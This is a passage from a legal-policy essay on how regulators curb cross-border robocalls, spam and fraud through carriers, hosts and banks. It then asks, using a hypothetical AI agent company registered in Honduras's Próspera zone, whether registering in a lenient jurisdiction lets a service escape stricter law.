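### The carriers that bring calls in

Sumco's warranty calls mostly stopped a year before the FCC imposed the fine. On 7 July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to carriers that were originating the calls and authorised all other American carriers to refuse their traffic. The Ohio Attorney General timed the state's lawsuit to coincide with this. Two weeks later the FCC ordered all American carriers to act against the calls. YouMail, which counts robocalls, saw warranty calls fall from nearly 30 million a day to under one million. Another firm, Robokiller, counted almost a billion in June and fewer than seven million in September.

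The FCC did not propose its fine until December 2022, so the fine can't explain the drop. Ohio's lawsuit may have frightened some of the people involved, but the order to the carriers is the more likely cause, because it made the calls harder to place.

The order worked because, despite registration in Panama, the group still bought nearly everything it needed from American firms. Its companies used accounts at three large American banks, sent calls through at least eight phone carriers, rented a server connected to 2,000 phone lines, and acquired about half a million American phone numbers.

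The robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice show the same contrast on a smaller scale. They reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024, two days before the primary election, and discouraged them from voting. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, $6 million, and by December it had referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Lingo Telecom, the carrier, had vouched that the caller was entitled to use the number displayed, which belonged to someone else. Within seven months of the calls, Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. Although Kramer was an American whom the FCC could easily reach, it got a quicker result from his carrier, which needed to stay in business.

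#### The 2020 lawsuits

American authorities had long treated phone carriers as neutral conduits for calls. In January 2020 the Justice Department filed two civil suits in New York against small internet phone carriers that passed on fraudulent calls from abroad, many of them from India. One of the carriers, TollFreeDeals, which a married couple ran from Arizona, carried 720 million calls in a 23-day sample. More than 425 million of them lasted less than a second, a sign that machines were dialling people who hung up. Some of the callers posed as the Social Security Administration or the tax authorities.

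The carrier argued that it had no part in the fraud. The government replied that the couple who owned it had received many warnings about particular calls and kept taking the traffic. A judge barred the couple from carrying calls into the American network, first temporarily and then permanently. The order closed one of the routes into that network for the scammers in India, even though they never appeared in the case.

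Agencies also began to coordinate more closely. A 2020 Department of Justice report describes a working group on robocall crime whose members included the FCC, the FTC, the Postal Inspection Service and the Social Security Administration's inspector general.

#### Registration and tracing

The FCC has since turned this approach into standing rules. Every carrier that handles American voice calls must file its plan for preventing illegal robocalls in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC created in 2021. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a carrier that isn't listed. The rules also cover gateway carriers, the American companies that first receive calls from foreign networks. Since June 2023 they have had to add a digital signature to calls that arrive without one. This signature marks the call as unverified, so the recipient's carrier is more likely to label it as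 spam.

An industry group traces suspicious calls back to their source. It asks the company that delivered the call which carrier handed it over, then asks that carrier the same question, and so on until it finds the origin or can trace the call no further. Carriers have 24 hours to answer. If the FCC tells a carrier that it is passing on illegal calls and the carrier doesn't deal with them, the FCC can order the carriers that receive calls directly from it to refuse all its traffic after 30 days.

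In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 carriers from the database, all of which had appeared in at least one trace. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Removal amounts to expulsion from the American phone network. The FCC has also tightened the filing rules. The National Law Review reports a base fine of $10,000 for each false or inaccurate entry and a duty to recertify every year.

The privacy group EPIC has urged the FCC to judge carriers by results instead of by whether they took reasonable steps, and to suspend any carrier that receives a third trace request within twelve months or has not paid its fines. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it harder to suspend carriers over unpaid fines, since the FCC may not hold an unpaid fine against a carrier until a court has ordered payment. A House bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would avoid this problem by making carriers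 post a bond before they start business, so that the money would already be in the United States when a regulator sought it.

### Hosting firms: McColo

Before regulators used carriers against robocalls, private companies used a similar method against spam. In 2008 criminals sent most spam through botnets, networks of infected home computers that take orders from a few central servers. McColo, a hosting firm in San Jose, California, housed many of those servers. On 11 November, after a Washington Post reporter presented evidence about McColo's customers, the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off without an order from a court or regulator.

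Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds overnight when McColo was cut off, but by late March 2009, about four months later, Google's email security service measured volumes at about the level of the previous autumn. The botnet operators had several ways to regain control of their infected computers. A few days after the cut-off, McColo briefly regained a connection through another network, long enough for the operators of one botnet to point their computers to a server in Russia. Another botnet was built so that its computers would look for new addresses when the old ones stopped responding. Researchers registered those addresses first but gave up as the cost mounted, and the operators took control again.

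Criminals can recover in this way because they rent so much of what they use. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an underground economy in which specialists sell capabilities and services that others combine into new schemes. Cutting off any of these suppliers can interrupt a scheme, but only briefly if the next supplier is cheap and doesn't vet its customers.

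### Banks

*Click Trajectories* (2011), a University of California study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, looked for a supplier that spammers could not easily replace. The researchers followed spam from the email to the sale. They gathered close to a billion web addresses from three months of spam and used software to visit the sites. They kept the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, and grouped them by the business that ran them. Tens of thousands of web addresses belonged to a few dozen sales networks.

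The researchers then attempted more than a hundred purchases of the goods, using payment cards whose issuer could tell them which bank had received the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for about 95% of the goods advertised in the collected spam. ICIR, a Berkeley research group that took part, reports that the Azerbaijani bank alone handled over 60% of the test purchases.

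Web addresses and servers offered no such bottleneck. A spammer could buy a new address for a few dollars and choose from many hosting firms. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and required a bank's agreement. The researchers suggested that banks issuing cards to Western customers should refuse payments of this kind to the few banks that served spammers. In *Click Trajectories*, a walkthrough of the study, Acolyer (2016) explains that spam remains profitable as long as its revenue exceeds its cost. Refusing a few dozen sales can matter more than filtering millions of emails, most of which would never have led to a sale.

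Brand owners then tested the idea by buying counterfeits of their own products, identifying the merchant account and complaining to the card network, which could penalise the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that occasional complaints achieved much less than persistent ones, which did serious damage because sellers lost accounts faster than they could replace them.

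Customers are also reluctant to change how they pay. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used the leaked database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police had its PayPal accounts disrupted, the service moved to Bitcoin, but most customers who had paid through PayPal didn't switch. The database covers only this service, so some of them may have gone to a competitor that still took PayPal.

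The 2011 figures are old, and they concern sellers who had to take card payments from consumers. A scammer who persuades people to send gift cards or bank transfers doesn't need a merchant account, so the method does little against many of today's phone frauds. It is much better suited to an agent service with monthly subscribers.

### Regulators working together

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign agencies that are acting against fraud, deception or similar practices, and use its own investigative powers on their behalf. It also confirms that the FTC can act against foreign conduct that foreseeably harms people in the United States, and against conduct in the United States that harms people elsewhere. In 2020 Congress extended the Act until September 2027.

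One example of joint enforcement is the case against the Herbal King spam network. Lance Atkinson, a New Zealander living in Australia, ran the network with Jody Smith, an American in Texas. They paid spammers to advertise pills and replica watches. The network shipped the pills from India, kept its websites on servers in China and took card payments through Cyprus and Georgia. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, considered it the largest spam operation in the world, and the FTC had received more than three million complaints about messages linked to it.

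The American, Australian and New Zealand authorities shared their evidence, and each then brought a case in its own courts. In December 2008 a New Zealand court ordered Atkinson to pay about NZ$100,000. In November 2009 an American court ordered him and his company to pay $15.15 million after they failed to defend the case. A month later an Australian court ordered him to pay A$210,000. The Australian and New Zealand judgments were easier to collect because he had a home or past ties in those countries. Smith, who lived in Texas, had to give up nearly everything he owned.

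The Herbal King case worked because the two men lived in countries whose regulators wanted to stop them, so those regulators did not need help from the governments of Cyprus or Georgia. If the zone company's founders live in Próspera, the FTC and its Australian counterpart would need help from a Honduran authority, which they cannot force to act.

Cooperation could still help with evidence. Suppose the Australian regulator is investigating Ben's 200 emails to Sydney (act 4). The zone company's records are on American servers, and the FTC may be able to demand them from the hosting firm and pass them to the Australian regulator. Regulators can also help each other by publicly identifying offenders, which takes less work. In 2024 the FCC publicly classified a group it called Royal Tiger as a threat to consumers. The group's members were in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates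 and India, and the classification was meant to help carriers and foreign regulators recognise them.

### Calls, complaints and losses

The warranty calls nearly vanished, but Americans still receive about as many robocalls as before. They got 4.2 billion in April 2026, or about 13 each, and at that rate the total for a year is about 50 billion. YouMail counted roughly the same number in 2021. These totals include lawful calls such as school closures and pharmacy reminders, so they are a rough guide to the illegal ones. Other measures have moved in different directions:

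| Measure | 2021 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID | 57,075 | 29,180 (2024) |
| Complaints to the FCC about sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call list | 97,677 | 73,028 (2024) |
| Do-not-call complaints to the FTC | about 5 million | 2.6 million (fiscal 2025) |
| Automated texts per month | 7.3 billion | 19.2 billion (December 2023) |
| Reported losses to imposter scams | $2.3 billion | over $3.5 billion (2025) |

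The fall in complaints is the best evidence that enforcement has worked. Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) reports that complaints in fiscal 2025 were still at about half their 2021 level. The FTC attributes the decline partly to its cases against internet phone carriers and the companies that supply dialling software. Complaints about false caller ID halved as carriers introduced signatures, as one would expect if the signatures worked. But people may also complain less because their phones now silence unknown callers, or because they have stopped expecting a result.

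Complaints have started to rise again. The FTC received more in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and complaints to the FCC about sales calls to listed numbers rose by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, volumes regularly fall after a big case or a new countermeasure, then recover as callers find a way round it, for example by using new numbers.

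Scammers can get around these measures by sending texts. Caller ID signatures don't cover texts, and texts have no equivalent of the carrier database. Automated texts more than doubled between 2021 and the end of 2023, and texts have become the most common way for imposter scams to reach people. Reported losses to those scams rose by about half while complaints about calls fell by half. Fewer people seem to be annoyed, but those the scammers reach are losing more.

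The long-term record on email is more encouraging. Security firms estimated that nearly nine in ten emails were spam in 2009 and a little under half in recent years, though the two estimates came from different firms. Much of the improvement came from filters, which made spam less profitable as well as less visible. No single enforcement case had as large and lasting an effect.

### The zone company's suppliers

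The zone company depends on four kinds of supplier, and for most of them there is a precedent in the record on spam and robocalls:

| Supplier | Closest precedent | What the company loses | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone carrier | The carriers in the warranty case | Calls to American phones | Days, unless the FCC tells every carrier to refuse |
| Card processor | The banks in *Click Trajectories* | Income from Ana and Ben | Weeks, and a new processor must agree |
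| Cloud host | McColo | The whole service, briefly | Days |
| Model supplier | None among the spam cases | The agent's abilities, until it switches | Days or less, with a possible loss of quality |

For calls like Ana's to Chicago (act 3), the phone carrier matters most. Any call to a Chicago mobile has to enter the American phone network through a carrier that has legal duties and could lose its place in the database. If one carrier dropped the zone company, the company might switch to another, but it could not do so if the FCC named it to all of them, as the FCC did with the warranty callers. An American block would not stop calls to Lyon or Leeds, which don't pass through the United States.

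The card processor can influence everything the company does, wherever the people it contacts live. The large card networks apply their rules worldwide, so a company that loses its account in one country can have difficulty opening another elsewhere. If subscribers had to pay in cryptocurrency, most would probably leave, as the PayPal users did.

A cloud host could shut the service down at once, but the effect would probably not last as long as it did in McColo's case. The botnet operators lost contact with hundreds of thousands of infected computers and had no easy way to reach them again. The zone company knows its customers and can keep a backup of its software, so it would move to another host and email Ana.

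Telephone law does not require a model supplier to police the calls its customers make, but the supplier may still act under its own terms. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices, had suspended the account behind the fake Biden recording. An American court could also issue an injunction against the zone company. Wherever the company was registered, the injunction would bind anyone who received notice of it and then knowingly helped the company disobey. The American host or model supplier could be in contempt of court for giving such help, even though the court could not reach the company's own assets.

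Cutting off the service would not get the stranger in Chicago his $1,500, because these measures stop conduct but don't compensate anyone. Carriers and hosts normally owe the zone company no money that he could collect, because it pays them for their services. His best hope is still the payments that a card processor holds for the company.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nearly all of the traffic that regulators cut off in these cases was illegal. Sumco called people without their consent, and the pill sellers could not have run their business lawfully. Most of what an agent service does is lawful, such as booking tables, sending ordinary emails and buying bicycles at its users' request. Even an unlawful call such as Ana's is made for a real user who has a reason to call.

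Such a call is also nearly impossible for a carrier to spot. Tracing starts from complaints and from patterns such as thousands of calls from one number in a short time, or calls that last a second. Ana's agent made one call of perhaps two minutes to one person. The digital signature confirms that the displayed number is genuine, but not whether an AI will be speaking or whether the recipient has consented. Even if the zone company placed ten thousand such calls a day for ten thousand different users, its traffic might look much like that of a busy call centre.

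The carriers' duty to know their customers may be more useful here than tracing. The FCC is considering what information carriers should collect before they let anyone place calls. A carrier could ask an agent service how it obtains consent, and whether it blocks artificial voices on calls to American mobiles without consent. Because the answers depend on the product's design, the zone company can give them once for all its users.

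Models are easier to replace than banks. Developers have published the weights (the files of numbers that make a model work) of many capable models, and anyone can download and run them. A zone company that lost its American supplier could switch to one of these, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. The company would still need a cloud host to run the model, and its agent might be worse at its job. A download can't replace a phone line or a merchant account, so regulators who want to stop a particular harm would do better to start with those.

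Pressure on suppliers also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. Few people missed McColo when it was cut off, but if a processor or a host dropped the zone company over its phone calls, Ana could lose the agent that reads her mail, and Ben could lose a tool his staff use every day. Neither would get a hearing first. Suppliers that fear liability tend to drop customers on thin evidence, because losing one account costs them little and a fine could cost a lot. EPIC's proposal to judge carriers by results would strengthen that incentive. The proposal makes sense for a carrier whose traffic is mostly scams, but it could make carriers refuse all AI callers, including those that call only people who have consented.

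In one respect, however, a legitimate agent service is easier to influence than a spammer. Sumco's organisers could abandon a company and start another, since nobody chose them for their reputation. The zone company needs subscribers who trust it with their email and cards, and it would lose them if it kept changing its name and bank. A letter from its carrier or card processor may therefore be enough to make it ask for consent before calling an American mobile. Because this demand is narrow, Ana and Ben could go on using the rest of the service.

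## Does registering in a lenient place let a service escape stricter law?

The zone company's founders may have chosen Próspera because they expected its rules to replace the stricter ones in Spain, Illinois and Australia. Offshore internet businesses have had the same hope since the 1990s, and it looks reasonable because regulators have a poor record of collecting fines abroad.

### Arbitrage, evasion and competition

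Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a more lenient law applies while the activity stays the same. Google did this with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where courts accepted the scanning as fair use, and then letting people in Europe use the service. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* (2025) that scanning in Europe could have made Google liable there, but that European copyright law does not cover copying in other countries.

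Evasion means breaking a law that does apply and expecting that nobody will enforce it. If the zone company's agents keep calling Chicago mobile phones with synthetic voices without consent, it is evading American law. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" more broadly, for any move abroad by a company that still hopes to serve its old market. Some conduct falls between avoidance and evasion, such as "avoision" of the EU AI Act.

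States may also compete openly by offering different rules, and a business that moves to one of them then operates under its rules. Minicircle, for example, ran its clinical trials in the Próspera zone, which is different from only registering there and phoning people in Chicago.

A company can use a lenient place to avoid a stricter law when the connecting factor, the fact that makes the law apply, is something it can change without losing customers, such as where it scans a book. The zone company can choose where to register and where to rent servers. But the American ban on artificial voices depends on where the stranger is when his phone rings, which the company can't control.

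### The escape argument

The case for escaping through registration has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of a company's seat governs the company.
2. An online service needs no presence anywhere else.
3. Foreign regulators can't reach a company that has no presence in their country.
4. So, in practice, only the zone's law governs the service.

The claim about the seat is true of the company's shares, directors and debts, but not of most of what the company does to other people, because the laws on consumers, privacy, calls and AI depend mainly on where those people are. A defender could drop this claim without weakening the argument much, though, because the conclusion is about practice, and a law that nobody can enforce makes little practical difference even if it applies.

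The zone company needs no office or staff abroad, but it depends on companies that have them. Its calls to Chicago pass through an American carrier, and Ana pays through a card processor that has its own licence to protect.

The claim about foreign regulators matters most, but it does not distinguish collecting money from stopping conduct. It is largely right about collecting money, since Ofcom has collected less than 2% of its online safety fines and European authorities are not known to have collected anything from Clearview AI. It is much weaker on stopping conduct. The car warranty calls had nearly stopped before the FCC proposed its fine, because American carriers refused to connect them. The zone company therefore has a good chance of keeping its money from a foreign regulator, but a much worse chance of continuing to make the calls.

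Registering in a lenient place also doesn't protect the service's users, who may have to pay if the service escapes liability. If the stranger in Chicago can't collect from the zone company, he has more reason to pursue Ana in Madrid, and Canadian courts are fairly willing to enforce foreign judgments against people like Ben, who lives in Toronto.

### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

Johnson and Post (1996) made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Law And Borders*, claiming that the internet had broken the link between law and territory. They reasoned that a message costs the same to send next door as to another continent, that an internet address need not show where a machine is, and that a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does. They concluded that people could no longer tell from borders which rules they were under.

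Johnson and Post also objected to governments that claimed power over any site their residents could open. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page that a local resident used. They replied that Singapore or Iraq could then regulate American companies, and every site would be under every country's law at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law, made by its users and system operators. Governments would defer to that law much as they let churches, clubs and stock exchanges make rules for their members.

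In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied that online dealings are not so different from telephone calls and letters, which also connect people in different territories. He argued that a state where someone suffers harm has a legitimate interest in regulating whatever caused it. He also distinguished mandatory laws from default laws, which parties can change by contract. Self-regulation makes sense for default laws, but many mandatory laws protect outsiders who never agreed to anything, such as a person defamed in a chat room they have never visited.

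Goldsmith thought people who feared being subject to every country's law were confusing the laws a state can write with the laws it can enforce. The island of Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world, but it could enforce that law only against people with a presence or assets there, people whose own courts would enforce its judgments, and people it could extradite. Most users therefore face little risk of enforcement by most countries.

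That answer is reassuring for the owner of an ordinary website, but it also seems to help a company that wants to escape stricter law. Goldsmith accepted that content providers could move out of a state's reach, as offshore broadcasters had done. He proposed that states act on the people and equipment inside their borders by penalising local users, imposing duties on internet providers or regulating the financial firms that handle payments. He did not expect this to stop everyone, but he thought regulation works if it makes the activity burdensome enough to keep it within acceptable limits.

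In the last reply of an exchange that *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace* (Holland) calls highly influential, Post (2002) argued that scale matters, because a legal system can cope with occasional cross-border disputes but not with a world in which nearly every transaction crosses borders. This objection is stronger now, since an agent may have to pick the right country's law dozens of times a day.

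Later law has mostly followed Goldsmith on the main dispute, but Johnson and Post got part of what they wanted. Courts and legislatures applied territorial law to the internet. But under the targeting tests in European consumer and privacy law, a site does not come under a country's rules merely because people there can open it.

Johnson and Post's theory would not protect the zone company anyway. They asked states to defer only if the online rules did not seriously harm the vital interests of "others who never visit this new space". The stranger in Chicago was one of those others, because he was not online and had only answered his telephone.

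### A game in three steps

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has police and officials and can easily detect violations. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move abroad and keep serving it from there. Moving is expensive for a car maker, whose products the government can stop at the border, but cheap for a digital service. Finally, the government either tolerates the move or extends its law to conduct abroad.

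The United States took that third step in 2018, after a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI the emails it stored in Europe. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data in response to a warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it.

When companies move to a lenient place, governments can respond by extending their laws to foreign companies, and most have already done so for agent services. Congress applied the ban on artificial voices, and later the rule on false caller ID, to callers abroad, and the EU AI Act has covered foreign providers from the start. At least on paper, a company that moves to Próspera now does not escape these laws by moving. Lancieri and colleagues think relocation is fairly rare partly because companies know that governments can respond.

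In a fuller version of the game, companies can also influence the country they move to. The jobs and tax revenue they bring give it a reason to keep its rules light while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which has long attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Próspera is a more extreme case because the zone's promoter controls the council that makes its rules.

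Lenient places would matter less if strict rules spread to other countries. The "Brussels effect" is the theory that a large market's rules spread abroad because companies prefer to make one product for everyone. For example, Apple put USB-C ports on its iPhones worldwide after the EU required them there. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this will happen with AI, because governments consider the technology too important to accept someone else's rules. They note that Apple and Meta withheld AI models from Europe rather than adapt to its rules, and they expect fragmented regulation with occasional cooperation.

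The USB-C rule spread because making two kinds of phone is expensive. Agent software, however, can easily follow one rule when it calls someone in Lyon and another when it calls someone in Lima, so the zone company will probably follow strict rules only where it has to.

### HavenCo

The best-known attempt to sell an escape from national law was on Sealand, a platform that Britain built in the North Sea for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. Neither Britain nor the United States recognises it, and since 1987 it has been inside the waters that Britain claims.

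A Sealand registration had already failed to help one American. In 1987 the authorities shut down Allan Weiner's pirate radio ship off Long Island, although it flew the Honduran flag. He came back the next year under Sealand's flag, with a shell company running the ship. The government obtained a restraining order within three days of his first broadcast.

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs started HavenCo on the Sealand platform to host data that other countries banned or that courts might demand (Grimmelmann 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). The founders thought revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but they got only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites.

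Some of the trouble was ordinary. The cable to England was late, and then the company that provided the connection went bankrupt. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

The larger problem was that few businesses had any use for the service. Its typical customer was supposed to be a company that kept its email on Sealand so that it could tell a court the messages were not on its premises. But the court had power over the company and could hold its managers in contempt until they produced the messages. To escape the court, the company would have had to move its whole business, not just its data. The gambling companies wanted to take payments from players, so they had to set up a company in the players' country, and they then usually rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, concluded that "Sovereignty alone has little value without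 commercial support from banks, etc."

HavenCo also had no protection against Sealand. In 2002 the Bates family refused to let it host a film-streaming business, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act. Lackey left later that year. He alleges that the family broke an agreement to pay the company's debts, took over its servers, kept computers he had left behind and owes him $220,000. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this and says he put a lot of work into HavenCo himself and got almost nothing for it. Sealand had no independent court to settle the dispute. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. Its website went offline in 2008, and Mother Jones' *The World's Most Notorious Micronation Has the Secret to Protecting Your Data* reported a relaunch about a decade after the original failure.

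The zone company is in a better position than HavenCo in one way, because Ana pays it to run errands and doesn't care how lenient Próspera is. But like HavenCo, it is vulnerable at home, because in a dispute with the zone's promoter it would have to rely on institutions whose legal basis the Honduran Supreme Court has rejected.

### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried to operate without a seat in any country. It began in China in 2017 and left when China banned such exchanges. Its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, but for years Binance denied having a headquarters, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the headquarters was wherever he was.

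Binance also had many American customers. The Justice Department's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* describes "a deliberate and calculated effort to profit from the U.S. market" without the controls that American law requires. Staff encouraged some of the largest American customers to hide their location, which was evasion rather than arbitrage.

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to US federal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The offences concerned money-laundering controls, sanctions and operating without registering as a money transmitter (IRS, *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution*, 2023). Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, stepped down and pleaded guilty in Seattle (Schwartz, Fortune, 2023). He later spent four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

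Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he could probably have stayed away. But the settlement let the exchange continue operating, according to Caixin's *Binance Pleads Guilty, Pays $4.3 Billion to End Legal Woes* (2023). Because Binance had to deal with banks and large investors, it gained more from continuing to operate than from remaining out of reach. In December 2025 it obtained licences in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with a regulator that banks take seriously.

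The case is weaker evidence about small companies. Three American agencies took part in an investigation that lasted years, and the sums involved justified the effort. They would not do the same over an agent service with a turnover of €2 million.

### The case for lenient zones

Zones have legitimate advantages, mainly that they make it possible to experiment with new rules. *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE* (2021), which Próspera's founder, Erick Brimen, wrote with colleagues from the company behind the zone, argues that officials and established businesses block reform in existing cities because they profit from the old rules. On empty land, nobody has such profits to protect. Such reform can be necessary. The paper cites a World Bank estimate that registering a business in sub-Saharan Africa costs 36% of an average person's annual income.

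Small jurisdictions can also move faster. Avey (2026), in *Why Jurisdiction Choice Is the Newest AI Security Filter*, praises Gibraltar for regulating AI through broad principles that it can adapt. His article is close to an advertisement for Gibraltar, but the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI by more than a year gives his argument some support. Avey also tells companies to ask whether customers and partners elsewhere will accept compliance with the lenient rules as sufficient, which is the difficulty for any service that sells abroad.

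A zone might write better rules for agents than large states have. The Dubai International Financial Centre has had a rule on autonomous systems since 2023. A zone could go further and require every agent service to carry insurance that pays foreign claimants. The stranger in Chicago could then collect his $1,500 from the insurer, which no regulator has arranged for people in his position. The coverage would have to be much larger than the roughly $55,000 that allegedly covered Seshat Bank.

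Protection from foreign governments is the strongest argument for letting a service escape stricter law by registering elsewhere. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American internet provider, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. Goldsmith notes that it soon began looking for ways to filter by country, but governments still try to control what people elsewhere may read. A service that hosts dissidents' messages has good reason to be based where their government can't enforce its orders.

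That protection depends on the host state's power and commitment. 4chan can defy Ofcom because it is in the United States, whose courts won't collect British fines. The Honduran zone Próspera offers much less protection. Brimen and his colleagues wrote in May 2021 that the zone's legal basis was secure, because changing it would take two-thirds of Honduras's highly partisan Congress and would breach investment treaties. Congress repealed the law unanimously eleven months later.

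Lancieri and colleagues think it is good for several local regimes to coexist if adapting products to each one is cheap, because countries can then follow their own preferences. This arrangement is fairest when the people who bear the risks have chosen the rules. Próspera's residents sign an agreement accepting its government, and patients who travel there for a trial at least know where they are going. People who get calls from the zone company's agents have not chosen the zone's rules, so the case for competition between legal systems does not extend to them.

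### Which services could escape

The zone company can't realistically escape. It has subscribers who pay by card, it rents an American model, and its agents ring American phones. A different kind of agent service could get much further, if it had all four of these features:

| Feature | What regulators lose |
|---|---|
| It is small and its founders are anonymous | The founders' travel and assets, and much of the reason to pursue the case |
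| Users pay in cryptocurrency | Pressure through card processors |
| It runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download | Pressure through the model supplier |
| It doesn't know who its users are | A list of customers to warn, question or sue |

Such a service could collect profiles of people in Lyon or send advertisements to Sydney with little risk of a penalty. It would still need a host, but it could move to another host within days.

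Making phone calls would be much harder for the service, because it would need a carrier willing to connect them, and American carriers must know something about their customers. Getting paid would also be awkward, because the founders would eventually need to exchange their cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and even Binance has had to keep much better track of its customers since its guilty plea.

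The service would also struggle to grow. Few people would give an anonymous company their email password and let it spend their money. When the website-attack service lost its PayPal accounts, most of its customers did not switch to Bitcoin. If the agent service did grow, it would become worth investigating. Its most likely customers are people who want an agent to do things reputable services refuse to do, such as fraud or harassment.

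Registering in Próspera would not help founders who try to escape the law by hiding who is behind the company, and it might make hiding harder. The zone checks applicants' identities and asks who ultimately owns the company, so registering would create a record of what the founders wanted to hide.
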